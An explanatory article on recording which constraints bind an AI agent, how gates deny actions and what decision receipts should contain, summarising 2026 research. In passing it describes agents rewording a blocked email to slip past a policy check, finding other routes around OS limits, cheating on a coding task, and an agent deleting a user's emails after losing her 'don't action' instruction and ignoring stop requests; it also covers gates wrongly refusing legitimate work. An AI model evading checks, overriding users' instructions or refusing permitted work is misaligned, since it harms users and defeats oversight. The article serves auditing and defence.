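# Reporting which constraints bind an AI agent at each step, and why it refuses

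## The question and the parts of a system that answer it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. An instruction is any directive that reaches the agent, including one in a document it reads, whether or not its source has any authority. A constraint is an instruction that forbids an action or sets a condition on it. Many systems check each action before it happens and block the ones that break a constraint. A decision record lists the action proposed, the constraints that applied, the outcome of the check and, for a refusal, the reason. Most of its readers did not see the check happen and have to work out afterwards whether the agent kept to its constraints.

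*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which a log omits a constraint that affected what an agent did. A company's agent looks up customer records and tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, a person approves the new version, and the email goes out. The log records only the lookup and the sent email. Both entries are accurate, and an auditor who reads them sees no sign of a problem. But the agent may have removed the customer details that triggered the block, or it may have kept them and reworded the email until the check no longer caught them. The auditor can't tell from the log which of these happened, or even that there was a rule.

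A retry after a block can be what the rule's author wanted. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a checker called FORGE and used it to stop a coding agent from uploading its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. An agent that uploads too early gets a denial, runs the scans and tries again, as intended. In another deployment, a team of agents searches drug labels for links between medicines and health outcomes. FORGE blocked 40 requests over 15 trials because the requesting agent had not yet obtained approval for its session. The agent then registered for approval and retried, and all 15 trials ended in the correct answer. From outside, these runs look like the email case, with a denial followed by a change and then a success. They differ in whether the change met the condition, which nobody can determine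 without a record of the denial and the condition that failed.

Agents often retry blocked actions, and less often recover properly from a denial. In the tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), another checker for agents, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when the checker gave no reason, or about 1.9 attempts per action. When the checker gave a reason, that fell to 1.4. Across all models tested, agents recovered from 5.5% of denied actions without a reason and 9.1% with one. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, reports 172 runs with at least one denied payment on three of its levels. In 15 of those runs another payment went through, and a list of completed payments would not show that these runs also had denials.

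### The path of a tool call

The model cannot send the first email itself, because it only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, one for sending email) and its arguments (the recipient, subject and body). The harness is the software that runs the model. It assembles the context, which is all the input the model has when it produces its next output, then picks the tool calls out of that output and passes them on.

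The tool call then comes to the gate, the component that evaluates a proposed action against the policy and decides on it. The policy is the set of constraints in a form that the gate can apply. FORGE's gate suspends the call and gathers facts about the action and its arguments, about the identity on whose behalf the agent acts, and about the earlier events that may have influenced the action. It then runs the policy's rules over these facts. If any rule yields a denial, the gate blocks the call, even where another rule would allow it. If no rule denies and at least one allows, the call proceeds. If neither happens, the deployment's default applies. One of FORGE's rules, in its logic notation, is:

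`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies action *a* if it sends something to an outside recipient, untrusted material has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. FORGE works out the last two conditions from the history of the run, and it treats each message from the model as dependent on everything in the model's context. A reworded email therefore still counts as carrying sensitive data, and if the other conditions hold, it is denied again. But rewording can get an email past a gate that only searches the text for customer names. Interpreting a successful retry therefore requires knowing what the gate examined, which is one reason to record the gate's inputs as well as its verdict.

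The gate sends a control signal of allow, deny or hold to the executor, the component that carries out the action or withholds it. A hold pauses the action until a person decides. For an email, the executor might be the code that passes the message to the mail server. Whether it does so depends on the signal and is unaffected by anything else the gate records about its decision, so that record could in principle differ from the signal.

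After a denial, the system also sends a message back to the model. In *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, this message is an artificial tool result describing what the failed rule requires of the agent. It joins the model's context like any other tool result and the run continues, so the agent can take another step after an email is blocked.

The last part is the audit log, the ordered collection of receipts and related events, such as approvals and errors, that an organisation keeps for later checking. A receipt is a structured record of one decision, with its inputs, the policy version, the outcome and the reason. Receipts need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that their gate Aegis, which signs its records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, where a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. A more serious limit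 is that FORGE covers only the routes its developers have instrumented. If an agent's own code writes directly to the network, that action bypasses the gate and leaves no receipt.

### Three events that look like a refusal

To a user, "it refused" means that the agent did not do what it was asked. At least three different events fit that description, and *LedgerAgent* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, has an example with two of them in one conversation. An airline customer wants to cancel a basic-economy booking. The model proposes the cancellation, but a gate outside the model checks the reservation data and blocks the call, because the booking is outside the 24-hour window and has no travel insurance, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. This is a gate denial. The agent explains the policy, and the customer demands that a supervisor override it. The agent declines and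 ends the conversation without proposing the cancellation again. This is a model refusal, because the model produced it without a separate rule evaluation, so the gate decided only one of the two refusals the customer heard. In this example the model was repeating a reason that the gate had supplied, but a model can also decline before it proposes any call, and then the gate has nothing to record.

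The remaining possibility is a technical error, such as a server timeout, an argument in the wrong format or a full disk. No constraint was involved, so retrying the same action may be sensible, whereas after a gate denial the agent needs to change the action or get the permission it lacked.

Errors and denials are easy to confuse, in both directions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents under security policies that the operating system enforced: a short list of permitted network addresses, directories that the agent could read but not write, and no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, and each one appeared to them only as an ordinary runtime failure. Some agents retried, some found another route and some gave up. These failures are best read as gate denials, with the operating system acting as the gate, but a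 log that only copied the error messages would record them as faults.

The reverse confusion, in which a technical error resembles a denial, occurs in SWE-agent, a widely used harness examined in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call. No policy forbade any of the three, so this is a technical error on the definitions used here, though to the model it looks much like a denial. The saved record omits both the rejected reply and the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, *Hearsay* found such gaps in 19, caused either by multiple calls in one reply or by an argument that the harness would not accept.

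### Who wrote the account

An auditor who asks why an email did not go out may get an account from the component that made the decision, from another component that observed it, or from the model, which composes an explanation when asked. These accounts are different kinds of evidence, even when their wording is identical.

The first kind of record is what a gate writes about its own decision. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gate runs on a separate machine from the agent and attaches a reason code to every decision. This is a short, machine-readable string, such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member`, that identifies the stated cause. The same string goes to the caller and the log. The gate in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also stores the rule that matched and a fingerprint of the policy version. The gate is closer to the decision than any other component, but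 because it writes its own record, a fault in it could corrupt both the decision and the record.

An observer's record has the opposite strengths. Suppose that the company's mail gateway, which the agent's team does not run, logs every message that leaves. That log is an independent record, meaning one written by a party that the audited party does not control. It can confirm the second email, its recipient and its time of delivery. It contains nothing about the first email, which never reached the gateway, or about why that email was stopped. An observer placed where effects occur cannot record what the gate blocked, so somebody also has to record the traffic between model and harness, as Dai and colleagues did in their experiments with a ledger outside the harness. Such arrangements are rare. In all sixteen agent frameworks that they audited, the harness was the only writer of the record.

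An invented case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues (2026), shows how much depends on which part of a system wrote a record. An agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log records a user's confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway's log records the delivery. The authorization server, which issues permissions, has no permission on file that covers the email. Someone who read only the agent's log would conclude that a person had authorised the email. But the firm's policy requires a permission from the server, so the email was a violation, provided that the server's log is complete.

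An explanation that the model composes afterwards is weaker than either. Where a separate gate made the decision, the model took no part in it and can only restate whatever reason was returned to its context. The restatement will often be correct, but it is still a claim. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) treats it as one even when the agent supplies it in advance. The agent sends an account of the action along with the proposed call, the server compares the account with its own policy decision, and a dedicated reason code marks cases where the account states a more permissive decision than the policy gives. Copying the model's words into a log does not make them stronger evidence, but readers do confuse them with the receipts logged beside them under the same timestamps. When Dai and colleagues had three language models read run records and label their own evidence,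 the share that each called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check of authorship supported.

The distinction only partly holds when a model refuses, because the same component makes the decision and writes the explanation. There may be no other account to compare that explanation with.

### What an auditor needs to settle

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. In the email case, somebody can do auditing by reading the log, but the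 system is not auditable with respect to that email, so accountability is not possible. Whether the agent evaded the check is *undecidable* because the available records are consistent with either answer, and more entries about other emails would not change this.

Refusals need records partly because some refusals are wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate. One policy instruction was to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, and the gate would have enforced that rule as written. The researchers caught another bad rule by replaying their rules over transcripts of earlier, unguarded runs. That rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs that had completed their task.

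Any refusal, including the blocked email, raises four questions. The first is whether the constraint was in force. A constraint binds only if someone with authority issued it, it has begun, and nothing has since ended or suspended it, but a gate can precisely apply one that has expired. The second is whether the record matched the control signal, since a receipt may show a denial when the executor received an allow. The third is whether the reported reason was true. The gate may have blocked the email because of its attachment and reported the recipient as the cause. The fourth is whether any record is missing. At least one is missing for the email, and nobody could tell that from the two surviving entries.

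## Working out which instructions are in force at a step

A gate can apply a constraint correctly only if it works from the constraint's current status, and that status can change several times in one run. Suppose that a purchasing agent receives four instructions in a week:

- A comes from the operator, the company that runs the agent, and has no end date. Any order over €500 needs a manager's approval.
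- B comes from the user and runs until Friday at 17:00. The agent may buy only from listed suppliers.
- C, also from the user, forbids all purchases from Monday at 09:00. The user lifts it on Tuesday at 10:00.
- D is a sentence on a supplier's web page that tells buyers to pay in advance.

The status of an instruction *i* at time *t* depends on six inputs:

`status(i, t) = f(issuer's authority, scope, start, end, events up to t, conflicting instructions at t)`

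Scope is the set of actions the instruction covers. The start and end may be clock times, as in B, or events, such as the end of a stocktake. The events up to *t* include any suspension, revocation or fulfilment. Authority depends on scope, because few issuers have authority over everything. The user can limit their own orders to listed suppliers, but their instruction to "skip the manager's approval" has no authority, because the approval rule belongs to the operator.

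D has no authority over anything. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the principle in the title of their design for financial agents, *Context Is Not Authority*. What an agent reads can inform a decision about permission but can't grant permission. The supplier may really want payment first, and the agent can usefully tell the user so, but the agent still needs someone's permission to pay. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply the same principle to text the agent writes itself. When their agent sets itself a new subgoal, the wording doesn't give it permission to act, and a separate check has to show that the new plan is no broader than the task someone approved.

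An instruction can also lose its source when notes are merged into shorter memories, as some agents do. D could survive as "pay this supplier in advance" with no mention of the web page. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source placed on its use. Storing a label of authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

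### The states and how they change

At any step, each instruction is in one of eight states, provided that the evidence is good enough to tell.

| State | Condition at time *t* | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Never authoritative | The issuer had no authority to give it | Nothing, though someone with authority can issue the same words as a new instruction |
| Pending | The issuer had authority, but the start lies ahead | In force, revoked |
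| In force | It has begun, and nothing has ended, paused or displaced it | Suspended, overridden, expired, revoked, discharged |
| Suspended | Someone with authority has paused it | In force again, expired, revoked |
| Overridden | A conflicting instruction with priority is in force | In force again, expired, revoked |
| Expired | Its end time or end event has passed | Nothing |
| Revoked | Someone with authority has withdrawn it | Nothing |
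| Discharged | Someone has done what it required | Nothing |

Suspended and overridden instructions both temporarily have no effect, but a suspension usually lasts until someone lifts it, while an override ends automatically when the stronger instruction ends. A system that deletes overridden instructions will therefore fail to restore them.

Only some instructions can be discharged. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues) contrasts the duty to pay damages after a car crash, which lasts until someone pays, with the duty not to speak loudly in church, which holds only while a person is there. Leaving the church doesn't discharge the second duty, which applies again on the next visit.

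Because discharge depends on earlier events, the same action can need different decisions in different runs. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a deployment agent may select an unreviewed build, and it may send production traffic to whatever build it has selected, but it may not do both until someone has recorded a review. Sending the traffic is the same action with or without a review, so a gate that checks only the current action will make the same decision in both runs and get one of them wrong.

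Legal theorists worked on this problem well before AI agents, since legislatures also postpone, amend and repeal rules. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), distinguish three dates for a legal rule. Its date of force is when the rule becomes usable in legal reasoning, its date of effectiveness (or efficacy) is when it produces legal effects, and its date of application is when the conditions it sets hold. If the user sends C on Sunday evening, a lawyer might call it in force from Sunday and effective from Monday at 09:00. Under the definitions used here, it is pending until Monday, because "in force" requires that the instruction has begun. Applicability is separate in both vocabularies. For example, A is in force all week but applies only to orders over €500. *Normative Change* describes variations and disputes over the legal terms for removing a rule or restricting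 its efficacy, so the designers of an agent system do better to define their own states than to borrow legal terms.

Retroactive changes need a second time variable. Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which usually ends a rule but preserves its past effects, from annulment, which cancels the rule's effects from the beginning. Suppose that on Wednesday the user says that C was a mistake and should count as never sent. There are then two answers to whether C was in force on Monday at 11:00. Governatori and Rotolo handle this by giving each rule both a time of force and a version of the legal system in which to judge it. C was in force on Monday at 11:00 under Monday's version of the instructions, but not under Wednesday's. An auditor who wants to know whether the gate worked correctly on Monday needs Monday's version, because the gate could not have applied a correction made on Wednesday.

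### The purchasing agent's week

The agent proposes five orders and may place each one unless a constraint forbids it. In the table, "applicable" means that a constraint is in force and concerns the order. "Met" or "failed" is the result of checking the order against that constraint.

| Order | A: approval over €500 | B: listed suppliers only | C: no purchases | D: pay in advance | Correct decision |
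|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday 11:00, €200, listed supplier | In force, not applicable | Applicable, met | Applicable, failed | Never authoritative | Deny |
| 2. Monday 14:00, €620, unlisted supplier, no approval | Applicable, failed | Applicable, failed | Applicable, failed | Never authoritative | Deny |
| 3. Tuesday 11:00, same order as 2 | Applicable, failed | Applicable, failed | Revoked | Never authoritative | Deny |
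| 4. Tuesday 15:00, €620, listed supplier, approved | Applicable, met | Applicable, met | Revoked | Never authoritative | Allow |
| 5. Friday 18:00, €200, unlisted supplier | In force, not applicable | Expired | Revoked | Never authoritative | Allow |

Orders 2 and 3 are the same order with the same outcome, but the constraints behind the outcome have changed. An agent that was told only "no purchases" on Monday would wrongly expect the order to go through once the user had lifted C. Order 5 would have broken B as it stood on Friday afternoon, but B expired an hour before the order. An auditor who checks the purchase against a list of instructions saved on Thursday will therefore report a violation that didn't happen.

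### When instructions conflict

A, B and C never conflict, because an agent can obey all three by buying nothing. A conflict arises if the user writes on Monday at noon, "Order the new printer today," because C forbids the order. In law, a new rule can change an older one explicitly, by naming it, or implicitly, by being incompatible with it. People who chat with an agent seldom name the instruction they are changing, so a system has to decide whether the user meant to make an exception to C or had forgotten about it.

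Defeasible logic, the formal system that Governatori and Rotolo use, gives a procedure for such cases. To prove a conclusion that rests on ordinary, defeasible rules, one finds a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold, then checks every rule for the opposite conclusion. Each opposing rule must either have a condition that fails or be weaker than some applicable supporting rule. If two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, the logic proves neither conclusion. In the printer example, one therefore cannot prove either that the agent may buy or that it may not.

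A priority between the rules determines which one prevails. Common criteria are that a higher-ranking issuer prevails over a lower one, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. Under either of the last two, the printer message prevails. But a message such as "this printer doesn't need approval" would also prevail over A, so any user could cancel the operator's rule by writing a more specific one. The status function prevents this by checking authority first. The user has no authority over approvals, so the function excludes the message before comparing priorities. It then ranks only instructions whose issuers were entitled to give them.

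Under FORGE's cruder scheme, in which any denial overrides all permissions, the agent can't buy the printer until someone revokes C or rewrites it with an exception. The scheme is inconvenient, but it prevents a misread message from allowing a denied action, so it seems a sensible default for purchases.

Priorities can depend on the date. Governatori and Rotolo use the example of water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007. A general rule forbade watering gardens, with exceptions for odd-numbered houses on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and for even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. In their formal version, the general rule and both exceptions exist all week, and only their ranking changes from day to day. An override can also be partial. Governatori and colleagues describe an Italian tax rate of 30%, reduced to 25% for residents of one region, where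 the general rate still applies to everyone else. A record that lists C as "overridden" on Monday therefore needs to show that the override applies only to the printer order, since C still forbids everything else.

### Why "cannot be determined" needs its own value

The system may lack the evidence to put an instruction in any of the eight states. The sender may be unverified, or the instruction may expire on an event that nobody reported. Two instructions of equal rank may conflict, as C and the printer message would without a priority rule. The wording may also leave the scope unclear. Tang and colleagues give the example of a spoken instruction to "relax drawdown checks for institutional accounts after-hours". A drawdown is an account's fall from its peak value, and the instruction doesn't specify the period for measuring it or what evidence would show that an account is institutional.

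A system that can only mark a constraint as in force or lapsed has to guess when the status is in doubt. If it treats the constraint as lapsed, it may allow a forbidden action. Treating it as in force is safer at the moment of action, but the record will then attribute a refusal to a constraint that may have ended, and an auditor can't distinguish that guess from a finding. This kind of refusal also needs a different remedy from an ordinary denial, because someone has to supply the missing fact, and the order may then go through unchanged.

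Zhu and Wang therefore give their gate four outcomes. Besides Allow and Deny, it can return Indeterminate when the checker can't decide, or Reauthorize, which suspends the run when a relevant policy or the recorded state of the world has changed since the last check. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a related design for credentials and services that agents acquire while they work, under which missing or ambiguous evidence never counts as a grant. Missing evidence can therefore block legitimate work, and Zhu and Wang accept in the first paper that an attacker could exploit this to stop an agent from doing anything.

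A decision can be clear even when one constraint is in doubt. If nobody could establish whether C was in force on Monday, order 2 would still clearly be denied, because A and B fail regardless of C. The decision on order 1 depends on C alone, so the gate should hold that order and ask the user.

### When a revocation has not reached the gate

The table above gives the status of each instruction as a matter of fact. Gates and models work from copies, which can be out of date. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this for agents whose permissions sit in copies at several gates, and they divide the withdrawal of a permission into six stages:

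- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sending system queues a signed notice of it.
- C2: the receiving server acknowledges the notice.
- C3: that server verifies the notice and stores it.
- C4: every gate concerned begins to deny the action and confirms this with a receipt.
- C5: no forbidden effect occurs through any of those gates during a stated period.

(These labels are unrelated to instruction C in the purchasing example.) Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. They also prove that evidence from C0 to C3 can't establish completion. Suppose two runs have identical records up to C3, but every gate in the first run gets the notice and denies the calls, while in the second the last handoff fails and one gate lets a call through. Anyone who sees only the first four stages must judge both runs the same way, so calling them complete would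 be wrong for the second. Only evidence from the later stages, or a stronger assumption about how the system behaves, can distinguish the two.

To measure the consequences, the researchers set up eight gates behind two receiving servers and blocked the connection between one server and its four gates. That server still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gates allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each wrote a file or a database row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second, separately built deployment. When the researchers restored the connection, the gates denied all 225 calls. The share of about 50% follows from how they divided the calls between the gates, so it is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice.

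A further test used a live agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks with tools, and revoked its permission just after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gate, the agent made 31 more calls over 17 runs, and the gate denied all of them. When the revocation stopped at C3, the agent made 344 more calls, all allowed, and changed files or databases 145 times. The difference is partly because an agent soon gives up when its calls are denied. The test covered one model on ten tasks, and only 4 of 60 runs passed the benchmark's check, so it shows what a stale permission makes possible but not how much harm a competent agent would do.

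In the purchasing example, the delay has the opposite effect. The user lifts prohibition C, so a gate that has not yet received the change refuses too much. If the change has not reached the gate by Tuesday at 15:00, the gate will deny order 4, although no instruction in force forbids it. To explain that refusal, an auditor needs to know both when the user lifted C and when the gate began to act on the change. A gate can check the version of its instructions before every action, but as Liu and colleagues point out, no protocol can deliver new information to a gate that is cut off. A gate that can't confirm its version has to refuse or hold actions that may be legitimate, or else risk allowing ones that someone has already forbidden.

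### Constraints that vanish from the context

Many constraints exist only as text in the model's context, with no gate to enforce them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of a run, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Such a rule works only while the model can read it. When a long run fills the context, the harness typically has a model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. A constraint that the summary omits is still in force, but the agent can no longer read it.

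In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of safety and alignment research at Meta. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages.

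Reports of the outcome differ. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete them. The cause is also uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. The agent also ignored several messages from her telling it to stop. Compaction alone doesn't explain that, since an earlier summary couldn't have left out messages she hadn't sent yet.

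Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a controlled version of the incident. An agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under nearly the same instruction, and after compaction it received a prompt to continue that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 afterwards. The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions, which included 28 of the 30 with deletions, so losing the constraint greatly raised the risk but often did not lead to deletions. When the researchers repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so a constraint can fail even when it is present in the context.

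In a wider set of tests, where the researchers inserted constraints into long conversations, summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary preserved 81% of 269 user constraints. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. The real sessions included many descriptions of what to build, and summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. An agent can rediscover what it is building from its own files, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. The user gave B and C in conversation, so they are vulnerable to this loss.

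Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints to keep. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated in these runs, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

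One remedy is to store constraints outside the text that the model summarises. Wang and colleagues added a component that extracts constraints from the conversation, keeps them in a separate list and attaches the list to each new summary, which raised retention above 90%. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness compare each summary with such a list and block or repair any summary that omits a constraint. But the list can go out of date. If the extractor copies "no purchases" on Monday and nothing removes it when the user lifts the ban on Tuesday at 10:00, the agent will keep refusing orders. Each entry therefore needs an issuer, a scope, a start and an end, and the system has to check at every step whether the entry is in force.

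## What a decision receipt contains

The gate checked order 2 once, on Monday at 14:00, and by Tuesday morning the user had lifted one of the constraints behind the refusal. To explain that refusal later, an auditor needs a copy of what the gate worked from. A short receipt for the order might read:

```
receipt        r-102, follows r-101
written        Monday 14:00:01, by gate G1
action         place_order: supplier S-90, desk chairs, €620
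principal      user U, through purchasing agent P
policy         version 7
instructions   A  applicable, failed
               B  applicable, failed
               C  applicable, failed
               D  never authoritative
state read     approvals for this order: none
               supplier list 12: S-90 absent
decision       deny
reason codes   approval_missing, supplier_not_listed,
               purchases_forbidden
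```

By Tuesday at 15:00 the agent has found a listed supplier and a manager has approved the purchase. The receipt for order 4 might read:

```
receipt        r-104, follows r-103
written        Tuesday 15:00:01, by gate G1
action         place_order: supplier S-17, desk chairs, €620
principal      user U, through purchasing agent P
policy         version 8
instructions   A  applicable, met
               B  applicable, met
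               C  revoked Tuesday 10:00
               D  never authoritative
state read     approval ap-31: manager M, Tuesday 14:20, this order
               supplier list 12: S-17 present
decision       allow
reason codes   constraints_met
```

### What each field is for

The action field, with its arguments, lets an auditor see what the agent tried to do. Both orders are calls to the same tool, so a log of tool names alone could not distinguish them. Nian and colleagues measure this loss with two numbers. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log holds for those actions. If reconstructing an order takes four fields (tool, supplier, goods and amount) and the log holds only the tool's name for every order, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

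The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. User U issued B and C for their own purchases, so an auditor can't tell whether B and C apply to an order without knowing whose order it is. If several people share the agent, its name doesn't show whose order it is. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' permissions, repeats another proposal's list of minimum audit fields, which also separates the agent's identity from that of the user or system it acts for. The list has no field for the policy version or the reason for an ordinary denial.

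The policy version identifies the rules that the gate applied. A version number alone helps only if the auditor can find out what that version contained and confirm that nobody has edited it since. A hash, or digest, helps detect edits because it is a short value computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data changes the value. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a policy hash that anyone with the policy files can recompute by hashing each file, listing the names and hashes in a fixed order, and then hashing the list. Joining the files before hashing would be ambiguous, because files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same result as files containing "a" and "bc".

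Even the exact policy text doesn't settle which instructions were in force. If B applied only until a stocktake finished, for example, an auditor would also need evidence that the stocktake had finished. The receipt therefore lists each candidate instruction with its status. In *Agent Auditing Architecture*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly call for auditing systems to capture authorization as "a time-evolving state". The receipt lists D, even though it has no effect, to show that the system rejected the supplier's sentence as an instruction rather than missed it. If a gate stops at the first failure, it should mark the remaining constraints as unchecked, because a blank could be mistaken for "met".

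Under "state read" the gate records the facts it relied on. Without this record, if someone adds S-90 to the supplier list on Wednesday, an auditor who checks the current list will think the gate misapplied B on Monday. Some of these facts depend on the agent's earlier actions. *AADP* (Saha, 2026) proposes a way to authorise actions one by one when several tools draw on one budget and approvals can expire. With such a budget, the same €620 order could be allowed in the morning but not in the afternoon, so the receipt would have to include the balance the gate read.

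The gate produces both the decision and the reason codes, so they can't show that the executor followed the decision or that the codes are correct. Order 2 has three codes because lifting C alone wouldn't have made the order acceptable.

The time comes from the writer's clock, so a reader has to consider the two together. If G1's clock runs two minutes fast, an order it stamps at 17:01 on Friday really arrived at 16:59, when B was still in force. The writer also matters for facts that came from another system. The line about approval ap-31 is G1's record of what the approval system returned. Under Farley's rules, a reader may count such a line as independent evidence only if the other system signed it and the signature is valid. The reader must also have got that system's key from outside the receipt, and must know that whoever signed the receipt doesn't control the key.

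Links connect a receipt to earlier records, such as the approval or a previous attempt at the same action. A shared reference number is a weak link. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this with a different kind of receipt, which ties a statement in an agent's answer to the source passage and the run behind it. The experiment moved statements from one record to another and counted how often a checker noticed. The checker caught 18% of the swaps when the citation and the run's log were stored separately, 23% when they also shared a run number, and 99% when a hash covered the statement, its source and the run. The experiment assumed an honest recorder. For order 4, the result suggests that the approval should contain a hash of the order the manager saw, so that nobody can attach ap-31 to a different purchase.

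### Deleting the approval from order 4

An auditor who checks a rule against a log can reach three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents* gives a condition for the third. Let *F(π)* be the set of fields needed to check rule *π*, and let *R(s)* be the fields about step *s* that the log holds. Then:

`If some field f in F(π) is missing from R(s) for every step s that bears on π, π is undecidable from the log.`

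The proof is short. Deciding *π* requires every field in *F(π)*. These fields can come from any of the relevant records, but none of those records contains *f*. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep, but it explains why extra entries could not settle the email case.

The same thing happens if someone deletes the line about ap-31 from the receipt for order 4. The auditor can still tell from the amount that A applied, and can see that the gate allowed the order. But the auditor can't tell whether manager M approved the purchase at 14:20, or nobody approved it and a fault in the gate let it through. The receipt still contains "A applicable, met", but that is the gate's own conclusion, which is what the auditor is trying to check. Complete receipts for ten thousand other orders would not show what happened with this one.

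The deletion has this effect only if no other record holds the approval. If the firm's approval system has its own entry for ap-31 and the order it covers, the auditor can use that instead. B and C are unaffected, because the receipt still shows the supplier, the list and the revocation. Nian and colleagues call the share of rules that an auditor can settle from a log its structural policy decidability rate. The deletion lowers this rate from three out of three to two out of three.

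If *F(π)* always includes the approval as a required field for A, the proposition makes A undecidable even for a €200 order with no approval on record, although the amount alone shows that none was necessary. It is more sensible to make the amount a required field for every order and the approval only for orders over €500. The proposition covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues leave open how to handle rules that someone has to interpret, such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer".

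Later analysis can't restore a field that left no trace anywhere, so designers need to list what an auditor would need for each constraint before deployment. For A, an auditor would need the amount, the approver's identity and authority, the order they approved, and the time of the approval, so recording only `approved: true` would leave out most of the required information.

### Four designs from 2026

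None of the published designs matches the sample receipts exactly. Two of the four discussed here are Internet-Drafts, working documents circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises many internet protocols. Both are individual submissions, which don't need the IETF's endorsement, and neither is a standard. Each draft lapses after at most six months and includes a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress.

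ACTA, the format in Farley's draft, comes from the company ScopeBlind. It is meant mainly for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. A receipt consists of a payload and a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The draft's sample decision receipt shows a gate refusing a call to `delete_database` with the code `tier_insufficient`, because the agent's trust level is lower than the tool requires. But the reason, the trust levels and the policy hash are optional. A valid denial needs only the receipt type, the time, the issuer, the tool's name and the decision. If they contained only those fields, the receipts for orders 2 and 4 would differ only in the time and the decision.

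An issuer can add evidence entries, each marking a type of evidence, such as consent or authorization, as satisfied, unverified, stale, failed or not applicable. The manager's approval could be one of these entries. But even with the approval system's signature, such an entry isn't tied to a particular decision, and Farley notes that the same signed claim may appear in many receipts. The reader has to judge whether the approval concerns the order in question.

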